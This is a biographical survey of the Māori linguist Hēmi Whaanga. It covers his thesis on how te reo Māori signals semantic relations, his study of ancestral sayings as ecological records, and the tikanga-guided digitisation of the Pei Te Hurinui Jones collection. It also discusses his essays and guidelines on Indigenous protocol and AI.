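# Hēmi Whaanga: Māori linguist and scholar of Indigenous knowledge and technology

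## Training and early research in Māori linguistics, to 2010

Hēmi Whaanga is a linguist of te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of Aotearoa New Zealand. DASSH, the Australasian council of deans of arts, social sciences and humanities, lists him as professor and head of Te Pūtahi-a-Toi, the School of Māori Knowledge at Massey University. He trained and spent the first part of his career at the University of Waikato in Hamilton, and later worked on digitised Māori collections. He now co-directs Abundant Intelligences, an international research programme on designing AI from Indigenous knowledge systems.

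Te reo Māori means the Māori language. In his doctoral thesis, *Case Roles/ Relations and Discourse Relations*, Whaanga (2006) places it in the Eastern Polynesian branch of the Austronesian family, with the language of the Cook Islands as its closest relative. Mātauranga Māori is Māori knowledge, including its methods and the ways it is passed on. An iwi is a Māori tribe or nation to which people belong by descent. Tikanga is customary practice and the values people use to judge what is proper in a given setting.

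Whaanga affiliates to Ngāti Kahungunu through his father, and to Ngāi Tahu, Ngāti Mamoe and Waitaha through his mother. He names all four, in Māori, at the front of the thesis. He then follows tikanga, as a guest acknowledging the people of the place, by thanking the Tainui people for their hospitality while he lived beneath the sacred mountain Taupiri.

### Study at Otago and Waikato

The thesis is under the name James Paul Whaanga, but he signs his articles Hēmi. In the front matter he thanks friends from the University of Otago and from Waikato, where he studied. He also thanks workmates from Ocean Beach, Broadley Mechanical and Project Roofing, so he had worked outside universities too. He credits his grounding in linguistics and te reo to teachers at Waikato, including Ngahuia Dixon, Ray Harlow and John Moorfield, and thanks Waratau Houia for inspirational classes and countless tutorials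 on the language.

Three people supervised Whaanga's doctorate. Winifred Crombie, the chief supervisor, had published a model of how meanings connect in discourse, which Whaanga adapted. Tamati Reedy commented on Whaanga's Māori. Diane Johnson had taught him in a master's class on discourse analysis, the study of how stretches of language longer than a sentence hold together, and he says that class motivated the research.

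### A learner's problem

Whaanga came to Māori linguistics as a learner of the language who could not work out why certain grammatical rules held in some cases and not in others. Grammar books helped only sometimes, but a lecture about English did help. It covered semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event, such as the one who acts, the one who perceives, or the point where a movement ends. He found this approach to sentence structure irresistible, but then discovered that he could not simply apply it to Māori.

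Whaanga first suspected that linguists who worked mainly on English and related languages had mistaken features of those languages for universal ones. That proved only partly true, because much of the research he was reading dealt with Philippine languages, which belong to the same Austronesian family as Māori. He decided the bigger problem was that some researchers had confused two kinds of meaning relation, even in work that covered both.

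Each kind depends on the idea of a proposition, which is an action, state or process together with its participants, independent of the words used to express it. Whaanga's example is *The boy saw the girl*, in Māori *I kite te tama i te kōtiro*. The opening *i* marks past time, *kite* is "see", *te tama* is "the boy" and *te kōtiro* is "the girl". Both sentences express the same proposition in different words and word order, and in both the boy is the Experiencer, the participant who sees.

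An intra-propositional relation holds inside one proposition, like that between the boy and the seeing. An inter-propositional relation holds between propositions. In *He left early because he felt tired*, for instance, it joins a result to a reason. Relations between propositions usually join clauses, but a single clause can carry two propositions. *His intervention caused her defeat* has one verb and no "because", yet it means that he intervened and that she therefore lost. An analyst who expects one relation per clause will treat the cause of her defeat as a participant in an event, and will begin to list participant roles that do not belong there.

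Whaanga devotes two long chapters of his thesis to earlier models, and much of his criticism resembles his reply to the linguist Robert Longacre. Longacre had distinguished nine varieties of a relation called Frustration, as in *He was poisoned but didn't die*. Whaanga replied that they were all cases of something blocking an inference that people would usually draw.

### The two models

For relations between propositions he proposed four types, which he divided into 21 named relations.

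| Type | Named relations | Example in English |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 2 | He tidied up and then left the building site. |
| Additive | 1 | He was wearing a rain cape and carrying a torch. |
| Associative (likeness, contrast, choice) | 11 | One structure was weak; the other was strong. |
| Causal | 7 | She built a new fence because the old one was damaged. |

*Inter-propositional relations*, a 2007 article drawn from the thesis, explains where the four types come from. Crombie had used three, based on David Hume's view that the mind associates ideas by resemblance, by closeness in time or place, and by cause and effect. Whaanga added the additive type for propositions that stand together with no order in time, comparison or cause between them.

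Whaanga admits that the number of relations in his model, 21, depends partly on judgment. For example, the second clause of *He was in charge of the project so he must have made the decision* is an inference, whereas an ordinary sentence with "because" gives a cause. In his literature review, Whaanga suggested treating such inferences as a variety of reason and result, but in his own model he made them a separate relation, "after much deliberation".

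His model of relations inside the proposition is larger, with 27 named relations sorted by the kind of action, state or process involved. Some of the names are difficult, but usually for a reason. Where other linguists write "Agent", he writes "Source (Non-Transitional)", meaning whatever an activity comes from. In Māori, the same small word, *e*, comes before the noun whether a person or a washing machine washes the clothes, and calling both "Agent" invites an argument about whether machines can be agents. He also borrowed from prototype theory, the psychological account in which categories have clear central examples and blurred edges, so he expected some cases to be hard to classify.

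### Six texts and what they showed

To find out how Māori signals these relations, Whaanga analysed six complete texts. Three, from the first half of the twentieth century, are by Sir Apirana Ngata, the Ngāti Porou scholar and statesman. The other three, from the end of the century, are by Tīmoti Kāretu, a former Māori Language Commissioner. Their subjects range from the insult that Māori are lazy to the kākāpō, a flightless parrot. Both men wrote Māori with great skill, so Whaanga was less likely to mistake an error for a rule. Ngaere Houia-Roberts, a native speaker, had already translated the texts closely.

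Whaanga chose to study written texts rather than speech for practical reasons. A spoken corpus would have required recording native speakers and then asking them to help interpret the recordings. Most of the likely candidates were elders with full professional and community duties, and he felt he could not justify asking them.

A sentence from Kāretu's kākāpō text shows how the analysis works. In 1852 some sailors came upon one of the birds, and *nā ā rātou kurī kē i whakamataku te kākāpō*, "it was their dog that startled the kākāpō". The dog is the source of the startling. Māori would not normally mark it with *nā*, but does so here because the sentence stresses who did it and the event is in the past. The phrase *me te aha*, roughly "and as a result", then marks a second proposition as the outcome of the first. In the second, the bird bursts out *i tōna rua*, "from its hole", where *i*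 marks the starting point of the movement. The end point would take *ki*, as it does later in the text when people send kākāpō *ki ngā whare taonga*, "to the museums".

The words *i* and *ki* also puzzled learners, since the same verb sometimes takes *i* before its object and sometimes *ki*. With *mōhio*, "know", a speaker says *Kei te mōhio au i te whakautu*, "I know the answer", but *Kei te mōhio au ki a Raukura*, "I know Raukura". Whaanga explains this by saying that the verb enters into two different relations. The answer is what the knowing ranges over, which takes *i*, while Raukura is the source of the experience, which takes *ki*. He says only that the model "appears to go some way towards explaining" the choice, and he is right to be cautious, because the explanation depends on an analyst being able to assign the relation without first looking at the preposition. Whaanga had no second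 analyst to test that, and he reports that he found it very difficult to tell the location of an event from the location of a thing.

Prepositions also do not distinguish every relation. When somebody makes clay into bowls, Māori speakers can mark both the clay and the bowls with *i*. The word *ko* accompanies whatever the speaker moves to the front for emphasis, and signals no particular relation.

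Two results about the relations between propositions struck him most. The first was that some signals are vague. *Engari* ("but") indicates only some kind of contrast, whereas *ahakoa* ("although") indicates a concession in particular. The second was how many parts of the grammar can signal a relation. A writer of Māori can signal a reason with a conjunction such as *nā te mea*, the noun *take* ("reason"), a preposition, or the prefix *whaka-* on a word.

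Whaanga found 16 of the 21 relations between propositions in the six texts. To fill gaps and check his results, he used two earlier studies: Winifred Bauer's 1981 Edinburgh thesis, which applied theories of semantic roles to Māori prepositions, and a 2001 Waikato thesis on relations between propositions by Waldo Houia, a native speaker from Ngāti Porou. After he added Houia's examples, only paraphrase lacked a Māori example.

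Returning to Bauer's work gave Whaanga his best evidence for studying the two kinds of relation together. One of her sentences is *I te whakatakariri o Tamahae, ka tangi ia*, "Because he was angry, Tamahae cried". Bauer had treated the anger as an abstract starting point, because it takes the same *i* as the place where a movement starts. Whaanga found two propositions in the sentence, the anger and the crying, joined as reason and result. On his reading, *i* has two functions, so the idea of a starting point does not have to cover anger. He concluded that some of Bauer's difficulties came from the models available in 1981 and not from the theory itself.

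Ngata and Kāretu wrote decades apart and came from different dialect areas, yet Whaanga found no major difference in how they signalled relations. He wrote that this "suggests, but by no means confirms" that neither time nor dialect has much effect. Three texts by each writer were too few to confirm it. Differences between two such accomplished writers would also be weak evidence about ordinary usage. Whaanga believed that both used a considerably wider range of signals than most present-day users of Māori, particularly the young.

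He acknowledged that the corpus was small and contained no speech. He also acknowledged that he was a second-language speaker and had not checked doubtful cases with native-speaker informants, although the translations and a native speaker among his supervisors helped. He had recorded no signal in the six texts for nine of the 27 relations inside the proposition, and warned that this might be only because the corpus was small. As a remedy, he recommended a large corpus of spoken and written Māori from different periods and regions.

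### Use in the classroom

Whaanga had meant to include a chapter on teaching but ran out of time, an omission he called unfortunate. He published on school Māori before he finished the doctorate. Kōmako's *Hēmi Whaanga*, an entry in a bibliography of Māori writers, includes a 2003 article with Crombie on a draft learning progression for Māori in the New Zealand curriculum and a 2005 article with H. K. Te Kanawa on meeting the needs of teachers.

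By the time of the 2007 article, Whaanga was a postdoctoral fellow at Waikato's School of Māori and Pacific Development. In it he describes a practical problem in designing a curriculum document for the Ministry of Education with Crombie and Houia-Roberts. The document's objectives were meanings a learner should be able to express, such as giving reasons, rather than grammatical forms, so teachers would need to know which forms express those meanings. The published descriptions were patchy, and the textbooks offered a very narrow range of forms. In a comparison published the same year, Anthea Fester and Whaanga found that the Māori textbooks they sampled, unlike the English ones, showed little influence from discourse analysis.

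Houia had noticed the effect on learners, who tend to use only *notemea* for reasons, *mehemea* for conditions and *hei* for purposes. The tables in Whaanga's 2007 article list fifteen ways of signalling a reason and its result, including *notemea*. A reader who knows only *notemea* may also miss a reason that Ngata expresses with a prefix. Houia based this observation on long teaching experience, not on a count of what learners write, and Whaanga said it needed more research before anyone could assert it with complete confidence.

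He also saw uses beyond the classroom, in dictionaries, translation and, "perhaps in the longer term", computer analysis of Māori texts. He mentioned computer analysis only briefly, at the end of his 2006 thesis on grammar, where he referred to research on labelling semantic roles automatically.

### Editing, and a successor

Crombie founded the journal *He Puna Kōrero* at Waikato in 2000 and produced nineteen issues before stepping down at the end of 2009. Johnson and Whaanga are listed as editors in the *Call for Papers* and front matter of the Journal of Maori and Pacific Development for February 2010. That issue was the first of two they dedicated to Crombie, with contributions from people whose research she had supervised. In their editorial, they praise her for preferring work that makes a difference to the least privileged over output for its own sake.

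Whaanga's own contribution, *Intra-propositional relations and their signalling* (Whaanga, 2010), covers the half of the thesis that the 2007 article had left out. It presents the model of relations inside the proposition and acknowledges that the model draws on Crombie's work. This time he had an informant, who supplied sentences for relations missing from the six texts. In *I rewa te pata*, "The butter melted", nothing marks the butter as the thing that changes; it simply follows the verb. The thesis had allowed that such gaps might result from too small a corpus, but these few sentences suggest that several are features of the language.

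The application to teaching came later, in Michael Taiapa's Waikato doctoral thesis, *Beyond Structuralism* (2023). The thesis proposes a description of te reo Māori for grammar books and textbooks that starts from meaning, and has a section on Whaanga's case roles, the participant relations of 2006. Taiapa counts fifteen of them, while Whaanga's own table has 27 names, and calls the study an important part of the overall aim of the research. Whaanga, Crombie and Johnson were all among Taiapa's supervisors, so the thesis is not evidence of wide adoption. It takes on the task Whaanga left undone in 2006 and adds interviews with teachers of Māori about how descriptions of the language affect their teaching, which Whaanga had not had time to do.

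## Māori knowledge in texts and digital collections at Waikato

Whaanga stayed at Te Pua Wānanga ki te Ao, Waikato's School of Māori and Pacific Development, for at least a decade after his doctorate. *Dr Hēmi Whaanga*, an undated profile by Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, a research centre at the University of Auckland, gives his post as research officer. He was a senior research fellow by October 2016, according to the university staff page cited in Kōmako. His thesis had dealt with how Māori sentences carry meaning, and he now used that knowledge of the language to study what ancestral sayings record about animals. He also led a project to put a Māori scholar's papers and treasures online.

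### Ancestral sayings as ecological records

Traditional ecological knowledge is what a people has learned about its environment over generations of living from it. In *Missing in translation*, Wehi, Whaanga and Roa (2009) argued that scientists often overlooked the wealth of this knowledge in Māori oral tradition, partly because they did not know te reo. Priscilla Wehi is an ecologist, and Tom Roa is a Tainui elder and was a senior academic at the School. Collecting such knowledge can be slow, and the three researchers cited a project on the tītī, or muttonbird, that took 14 years. Sayings and songs already written down offered a faster way to collect it, provided that someone on the team could read them properly.

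Whaanga was lead author of one of the later papers Wehi lists in *Language and biodiversity*, a 2018 study with Wehi, Murray Cox, Roa and Ian Kusabs of the sea and fresh water in whakataukī. These are short sayings in which Māori hand down advice, observations and memories of events. The researchers took 2,669 sayings from a standard published collection and added more from an earlier one, for a total of 3,421. Of these, 233 mention marine or freshwater animals, about 35 per cent of the sayings that mention animals.

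The method was partly automatic. The team used a simple program to remove grammatical words such as *he* ("a") and *te* ("the"), counted the remaining words, and mapped which species names occurred in the same sayings as the most common words. Removing the grammatical words required someone who knew the language. *Roto*, for example, usually means "in" but also means "lake", so deleting every *roto* would have removed references to lakes from a study of fresh water.

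The most common words were *ika* ("fish"), with 44 occurrences, *mate* ("dead", "ill" or "beaten"), with 25, and *kai* ("food"), with 22. *Ika* is also an idiom for an enemy or for someone killed in battle, and *te ika a Tū* ("the fish of Tū", the god of war) refers to those lost in war. An ecologist who relied on the literal meaning could therefore misread the count for *ika* as a measure of how much Māori talked about fishing. Similarly, *kākahi* is the name of a freshwater mussel, but *kākahi whakairoiro* can refer to an orca or to a chief of high rank.

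Other sayings are about both animals and people. *He ua ki te pō, he tuna ki te ao* means "Rain at night, eels in the morning", and it records that eels travel overland in the rain on their way to spawn. A variant is also military advice: attack at night in bad weather, when the enemy can neither see nor hear you coming. Another saying is a rebuke to a fisher who set an eel-pot in the main flood, after the first rise of the river had carried the eels down. It applies to bad timing in general, but it makes sense only to someone who knows when eels migrate.

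Where the team could identify the animal, 82 per cent of the references were to sea creatures and 18 per cent to freshwater ones. They dated the sayings using clues in the language and in the history and customs mentioned. References to sea creatures became less common over time, while references to freshwater ones became slightly more common in sayings dated to 1500–1650, mainly because of mussels and eels.

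This last result is the weakest. It rests on 32 freshwater references spread over several centuries, in sayings that collectors wrote down only after Europeans arrived, so a few wrongly dated sayings could produce the increase or hide a larger one. The general approach has better support. In 2013 Wehi, Cox, Roa and Whaanga compared sayings about sea life with archaeological evidence of what Māori ate, and found that the two agreed well. The sayings also preserve attitudes that shells and bones cannot. Sharks, for instance, tend to appear alongside death and people, because Māori admired the way a shark fights to the end and wanted the same of warriors. In 2018 the same four researchers, with Wehi as lead author, published another paper on what oral tradition reveals about how people perceived the extinction of large animals.

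Māori also recorded observations of nature in the maramataka, the lunar calendar. Whaanga has worked on projects about Māori astronomy and about taxonomy and naming, according to Massey University's *Te Pūtahi-a-Toi, School of Māori Studies staff*. With Keegan and Apperley, he edited *He Whare Hangarau Māori* (2017), a collection of 27 chapters on Māori language, culture and technology. It includes a chapter on the maramataka by Liliana Clarke and Pauline Harris, and one by Harris on teaching Māori astronomy with portable planetariums.

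### A gift that stays with the giver

Whaanga's own chapter in that book looks back on his work with the collection of Pei Te Hurinui Jones (1898–1976). Jones, of Ngāti Maniapoto, was a genealogist and an adviser to the leaders of the Māori King movement, and he translated three of Shakespeare's plays into Māori. Whaanga, Bainbridge and colleagues (2015) estimate in *He Matapihi Mā Mua, Mō Muri* that Jones left between 30,000 and 40,000 pages. He also left taonga (treasures), including cloaks, weapons, genealogical scrolls and ear pendants that Māori kings had worn.

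Brian Hauāuru Jones, his son, deposited 64 boxes of manuscripts with the Waikato library in 1990. In 2002 he talked to Rangiiria Hedley, a relative and conservation expert who worked at the School, about sending the rest. Whaanga, then four years from finishing his doctorate, began as Hedley's assistant. In June 2003 Whaanga and Hedley drove to Taupō with Roa and a librarian to collect the books, photographs, cloaks and other taonga.

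The first decision was what kind of transaction this was. Anderson (2012), in *An exploration of the ethical implications of the digitisation and dissemination*, gives the fullest account. Michela Anderson wrote it as a master's thesis while following the project and later co-wrote the 2015 article, so hers is an insider's view. University staff asked Brian Jones how he wanted to handle copyright, how other scholars might use his father's work, and which ceremonies would be proper. Roa then set out five Māori terms for exchange:

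| Term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Koha | Someone gives freely, and an equally formal gift may come back later. |
| Takoha | Someone gives freely, with a looser expectation of return. |
| Tuku | Someone gives and expects nothing back. |
| Riro | Someone acquires a thing. |
| Hoko | People barter, buy or sell. |

After long negotiations, the family, the School, the library and the university's lawyers agreed on *takoha*, which the lawyers wrote into a deed of custodial gift. Under the deed, Brian Jones kept ownership and copyright, and the university received custody. In return, the university promised to insure the collection and store it to the same standard as its other heritage collections. It also recognised that the donor kept mana (authority and standing) over the collection. Other clauses dealt with copying, embargoes, family visits and income. Whaanga adds that if the terms of the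 gift change for any reason, the university must return the collection to the family.

In the deed, Brian Jones acts with the consent of the family and of the descendants of his father, Pei Jones. This settled who could consent for the objects and manuscripts, but left largely unsettled who could consent for the knowledge in them. Pei Jones had spent much of his life recording the genealogies and traditions of the Tainui tribes, so much of the content came from iwi, hapū (subtribes within an iwi) and other families.

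In response, the team set up an advisory group that included people from the Jones family, Ngāti Tūwharetoa, Tainui and Ngāti Maniapoto, as well as from the School, the library and a Waikato research institute. The family and the library chose their own representatives, and senior researchers found the others through their professional and tribal networks. The group could give informed advice, but it could not realistically consent for every family whose genealogy Jones had written down. Anderson regretted that she had no time to compare the group's opinions with those of the wider Jones family.

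### From a room to a screen

Te Arikinui Dame Te Atairangikaahu, the Māori Queen, had already opened a room for the physical collection in the university library in July 2004. Hedley and Whaanga had arranged it like a whare puni, an ancestral meeting house. They shelved the books that Jones had consulted on the right, the side for visitors, and his own manuscripts on the left, the side for hosts. The taonga are at the back wall, the place for chiefs in a meeting house. In the drawers, the ear pendants are placed higher or lower according to genealogy, with a space between King Pōtatau's and Te Rauparaha's because the two leaders had repeatedly clashed.

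All parties agreed never to separate the collection, which most libraries would have divided by subject, although library staff still catalogued the books by the Library of Congress system. Visitors can see from the arrangement who was related to whom and who had fought whom, which an ordinary search box would not show.

During discussions of the gift, Brian Jones had raised the possibility of digital access for family members, scholars and researchers. Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga agreed to fund the work, which began in 2010 with Whaanga as principal investigator. The aim then broadened, and Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga's *About this research* describes a digital collection that the general public could search, built on the same tikanga as the room. Public searching and that tikanga are in tension, because people searching from home do not pass a librarian first, as visitors to the room do.

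### What is sacred, and who decides

Whaanga led the advisory group's discussion. He began with a welcome and a prayer in the room with the taonga, so that people could see and touch them before discussing digitisation. In a conference room, he then asked the group how a digital collection would differ from the physical one. Most accepted that digitisation should go ahead and were more concerned with how it would be done and how it would affect Jones's mana.

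The hardest part was deciding what to restrict. Something tapu is sacred and restricted, while something noa is ordinary and free to use. One participant remembered bringing home an original copy of *King Pōtatau*, Jones's biography of the first Māori king, as a proud new student. An elderly woman in the family wept and asked not to be shown it, because it was too tapu. Publication had not made the book noa for her. Another participant thought that the real tapu stayed with the physical collection, and that a digital version was only a link to it.

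If tapu extends to copies of the words, a scan of a genealogy needs as much protection as the scroll, but if it belongs only to the scroll, the team can share the scan more freely. Anderson reports that the group never clearly defined tapu and noa, and that one member suggested they perhaps did not need to, since the ideas could guide decisions without a definition. That is reasonable among people who know one another and share the same customs, but a computer has to either show a page or withhold it.

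The group had clearer views about context. Jones had been careful to credit the people whose knowledge he recorded, and the group wanted the same care taken in the digital library. One participant wanted to remove shortcuts so that users would have to go through the explanatory material to reach an item. Another replied that if people got fed up without a shortcut, perhaps the information did not matter much to them.

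Sacred content could also be published. In 2013 Whaanga helped to edit *He Tuhi Mārei-kura*, Jones's account of the creation from the priestly lore of Tainui, for publication in Māori and English. The room, Mahi Māreikura, had been named after the manuscript.

### What the software could enforce

The team built the library with Greenstone, free software for digital collections that Waikato researchers had developed. The team knew the software well enough to alter it, and Whaanga liked that other iwi could reuse any improvements at no cost. So the tools were to be open to everyone, whatever the team decided about the contents.

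In a conventional digital library, readers can only read, while a librarian manages the collection through a separate program. In *An Interactive User Management System for Multilingual Documents*, a master's thesis in engineering written for the project, Cader (2012) set out to make both reading and managing possible in the web browser. Users with an editing role could log in to add or delete documents, correct their text, change their descriptions and merge sections. In principle, a relative in another town could correct a name in a genealogy without asking a librarian to do it.

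The team used a second program, Expeditee, to reproduce the layout of the drawers on a touch screen in the room. A visitor who touches a pendant sees its catalogue entry, and a second touch brings up a detailed photograph. Curators can move the items about on the screen, and the two programs exchange changes without losing anything.

The project's most widely useful product was a statistical program that restores missing macrons, the bars that mark long vowels in Māori. The team built it because the software that turned scanned pages into text lost the macrons, and trained it on correctly written texts. Whaanga and colleagues report that it is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The team made it free online, and the Ministry of Justice adopted it for transcripts of the Waitangi Tribunal and the Māori Land Court.

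The permissions described in the 2015 article control who may edit, and restricting what people could read took longer. The advisory group had wanted families, hapū and iwi to check the content themselves and identify anything the library should embargo, but Whaanga and colleagues still listed this as future work in 2015. They had tested the editing system with expert users, and those they mention were staff of the School, the library and the computer science department.

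Two years later Whaanga described a "proof of concept" for editing and embargoing content, but in the same chapter's conclusion he wrote that the repository's features let the family do both. The first description is safer to rely on. A working model shows that the family could control access, but he gives no example of a relative withholding a page.

New users can register online for the Pei Jones Digital Library, but the taonga themselves have stricter protection. The University of Waikato closely monitors access to the room that holds them, asks visitors to fill in a form and prefers a day's notice. It also asks anyone who uses the collection to uphold the mana and dignity of the people and places in it.

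Copyright gives the family some further control over Jones's works until it expires in 2026, according to a timeline in Anderson's thesis. After that, anyone who wants to keep one of his published texts out of circulation will have to rely on persuasion and tikanga, because the deed binds only the university.

Whaanga also co-wrote a more systematic answer to the question the advisory group had left open. In another chapter of the 2017 book, Māui Hudson, Tiriana Anderson, Te Kuru Dewes, Pou Temara, Whaanga and Roa turn ten Māori concepts into questions about a set of data. Tapu becomes "How sensitive is the data?" and noa becomes "How accessible should this data be?" Other questions ask whether the community would support the use and whether the user already has a relationship with the data. They argue that the more sensitive or valued the data is, the more control Māori should have over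 it. For data in the middle range, they suggest consulting Māori or telling them about the use. Data of low value as taonga could be released under an open licence.

A project like the Jones library could use this approach to set different rules for different pages. It also allows openness to be decided case by case, after asking about the people concerned. But the six authors do not explain who should answer the ten questions, or what to do when the answers conflict, as they would have for the student and the woman who wept over *King Pōtatau*. They left choosing specific tikanga for each level of control to the next stage of their work.

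## First writing on AI, 2019 to 2023

Whaanga's first essay on AI, *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?* (2020), takes its title from a question Professor Rangi Mātāmua asked. Mātāmua was one of the cultural and technical experts Whaanga had brought together in Aotearoa and asked about Māori protocols, world views and new technology. They discussed who should control data, how to deal with racism built into software, and whether there could be Māori ways of coding or a Māori AI. Whaanga describes the exchange in the essay, and a footnote refers readers to Ātea, the research project he was then leading.

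### Ātea

The project began with a remark by Rikirangi Gage, a leader of the iwi Te Whānau-ā-Apanui. At a workshop run by Science for Technological Innovation (SfTI), a New Zealand government research programme, he imagined himself as a hologram two or three hundred years from now, explaining the star compass to his descendants. According to SfTI's *Ātea*, Whaanga developed the idea into a plan for a digital space where Māori could engage with their language, culture and knowledge. The word *ātea* means a wide expanse, or something clear and unobstructed.

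SfTI's slides, *Ātea* (2019), name Whaanga as project lead, and he also ran the project's work on tikanga. SfTI funded Ātea with $4.2 million from 2018 to June 2022. In *Tikanga in technology*, Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson (2025) date the project to 2020–2024, but the slides show that it was under way by 2019, so SfTI's starting date is safer.

Ātea was meant for people who live far from their ancestral lands. More than 250,000 Māori live overseas, according to the slides, and SfTI reports that 80 per cent of people born in Bluff, at the bottom of the South Island, now live elsewhere.

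More than thirty people worked on the project. One group extended Greenstone, the software behind the Pei Jones library, so that it could grant people access based on their iwi, hapū and family, even if they belonged to several. Another group made tools for te reo Māori, including speech recognition. A third worked on virtual reality with Te Rau Aroha, a marae (communal meeting place) in Bluff.

The technologists wanted to scan the meeting house at Te Rau Aroha straight away, but the marae's leaders first asked them to work on a local story about the navigator Tama Rereti, which the marae's chair, Bubba Thompson, had made into a book. Whaanga and colleagues call this a test. If the team treated the story properly, it could go on to the house and its genealogies. The team then built a virtual copy of the house and recorded Thompson in three dimensions, telling stories inside it. He has since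 died, so the recordings already do part of what Gage imagined, but they cannot answer questions. A hologram that could answer them would need AI.

Whaanga's group had to work out what tikanga would require of such a thing. Ātea's advisers asked whether an AI has a *wairua* (soul) or a *mauri* (life force). The group held more than ten one-to-one sessions with Sir Pou Temara, who had helped write the ten questions about data in the 2017 book. Temara composed three *karakia* (ritual chants): one for clearing the digital pathway, one for building the technology, and one for dealing with the knowledge once people can use it. The group had mainly seen the dangers of making a digital double of Temara, but it began to consider the possibilities when he talked about his grandchildren speaking with one.

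Some of this came after the essay, since trials at the marae began only in early 2021. But by 2019 Whaanga was already running a project that included AI among its tools, so he wrote about the technology as someone involved with it.

### Two workshops on O‘ahu

In 2019 Whaanga attended two workshops on Indigenous protocol and AI on the Hawaiian island of O‘ahu. Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, organised them with a small committee. Thirty-five people from Aotearoa, Australia, North America and the Pacific, most of them Indigenous, accepted invitations. They included engineers, artists, historians, a neuroscientist and a hula teacher. They met for two days in March to discuss what their relationship with AI should be. Thirteen of them, including Whaanga, returned at the end of May for about a week of writing.

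The results appeared in January 2020 as the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*. The organisers had set aside three sessions over the two days in March for protecting cultural knowledge. The participants agreed to keep the audio recordings to themselves and to review the paper before publication, so that nothing that needed to stay within the group would become public. Whaanga knew this problem from the Pei Jones collection.

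Lewis edited the paper, and Whaanga was one of three editorial advisers. It deliberately mixes essays, poems, artworks and software designs. The participants wrote that none of them spoke for their own communities, let alone for Indigenous peoples in general. The unsigned pieces, including a set of design guidelines, belong to the whole group. Whaanga signed only the essay, so it is the best evidence of his own views.

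### Revolution or colonizer

Whaanga begins with the common claim that change is inevitable, and asks whether AI is therefore a fait accompli for Indigenous peoples. He describes Indigenous knowledge as intellectual capital that families and tribes have built up over generations. People carry it in stories, songs, place names, ceremonies and genealogies, and pass it on by word of mouth, which makes it vulnerable to globalisation. He sees globalisation as a drive towards a single culture.

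Whaanga then turns to language. He cites an estimate that at least half of the world's languages will face extinction by the end of the century, and adds that many of them, perhaps most, will be Indigenous. When a people loses its language, it loses access to the rest of its culture, then its identity and history, and finally its power. He asks whether AI will speed up this loss.

He does not say how it would. Other participants' experience suggested otherwise. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, was working with Te Hiku Media, an iwi broadcaster, on software that transcribes spoken te reo. Peter-Lucas Jones, who ran the broadcaster and was also on the Ātea team, hoped to use such tools to make the knowledge of plants, food and waterways in its recordings of native speakers accessible. Moses also mentioned that Google and Facebook had much more computing power than any community or university,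 which might have helped Whaanga's argument. If only a few companies can afford to build the best systems, those systems are likely to reflect the companies' languages and assumptions.

Whaanga then discusses colonisation, which ordinarily means invading and taking control of a place, or taking something over for one's own use. He adds a broader sense from the philosopher Marcelo Dascal, in which ways of thinking spread through institutions such as the family, religion, science, the media and education. He also quotes the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who held that economic and political control is never complete without control over how people see themselves. Whaanga needs the broader sense because AI does not invade places. A technology that influences what people read and learn could still colonise their minds, if that means changing how they understand themselves.

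Whaanga's example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles without permission and used it for political advertising. He calls this modern-day colonialism, a description he takes from a news report quoting a whistleblower. The case fits his definitions fairly well, since the company took something for its own use and then tried to influence how people thought, although the Facebook users were not a colonised people. It is a weak example of AI, because he describes the taking and misuse of data but does not say what part AI played.

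Jones gave a better example in an interview printed in the same volume. He said Māori make up more than half of New Zealand's prisoners but only about 15 per cent of the population. He argued that this was partly because courts jail Māori for offences that white people get away with, and he warned against using such data for law enforcement. Here the AI system itself would cause the harm, to a people the state had already colonised.

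The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group also credits Whaanga with a stronger argument than he makes. In the introduction to the position paper, the group writes that he discusses how AI systems' dependence on vast amounts of data puts traditional knowledge at risk of global appropriation. That argument is serious and would have connected Cambridge Analytica to AI, but in the essay he mentions data sovereignty only twice, once in a list of topics from the Aotearoa gathering and once in describing another report.

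His last piece of evidence is the AI principles that governments, companies and professional bodies had been publishing. He found that they covered the common good, fairness, privacy, and limits on machines that could hurt or deceive people, but rarely Indigenous rights. The one exception he names is a 2019 report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies. This was a quick reading, not a systematic count, but it is still the most solid part of the essay because readers can check the documents themselves.

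Whaanga writes that no single paper or conversation could answer Mātāmua's question, and he leaves it to the generation that grew up with digital technology. His list of names for that generation, from "digital natives" to "i-generation", had already appeared in *Iwi, institutes, societies & community led initiatives*, an introduction he wrote with Simmonds and Keegan about digital technology and Indigenous data. He seems to have been extending an older concern to AI, which would explain why his main example is about data.

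He concludes that Indigenous peoples must take part in setting the global principles, so that nobody uses AI to spread bias, inequality and sameness. That follows even if the question stays open, since they would want a say either way. But he does not say what they should ask for. In a later interview for SfTI's *Ending with impact*, about a project that followed Ātea, he put more weight on building things first. He wanted to lay a foundation for tikanga and te reo in virtual reality rather than wait for "the next Silicon Valley wave".

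### Seven guidelines

The group's guidelines give more detail on what to ask for. In *Relation-Oriented AI* (2023), Brown, Whaanga and Lewis restate them for digital humanities scholars. Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar of Indigenous politics and media, had helped to organise the workshops. The wording hardly differs from the unsigned 2020 version, so the chapter is evidence that Whaanga supports the guidelines, but not that he wrote any particular one. His contribution is clearer in the passage on AI declarations, which closely follows his essay and adds a New Zealand report on government use of AI to the short list of exceptions.

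The three start from protocol, a community's customary rules for proper conduct, including how to receive new people, things and knowledge. They argue that when something as new as AI arrives, a community needs to work out protocols for it.

| Guideline | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Locality | Design AI with particular communities, so that it helps to care for them and also connects them to the wider world. |
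| Relationality and reciprocity | Build in the ways humans and nonhumans depend on each other, and let each community decide where AI belongs among them. |
| Responsibility, relevance and accountability | Answer first to the communities that the system is for. |
| Governance from Indigenous protocols | Base rules about the use, role and rights of AI on customary rules. |
| The cultural nature of computing | Recognise their own cultural assumptions and make room for other people's. |
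| Ethical design of the extended stack | Judge every part of a system, from the mine to the dump. |
| Data sovereignty | Leave communities in control of their data. |

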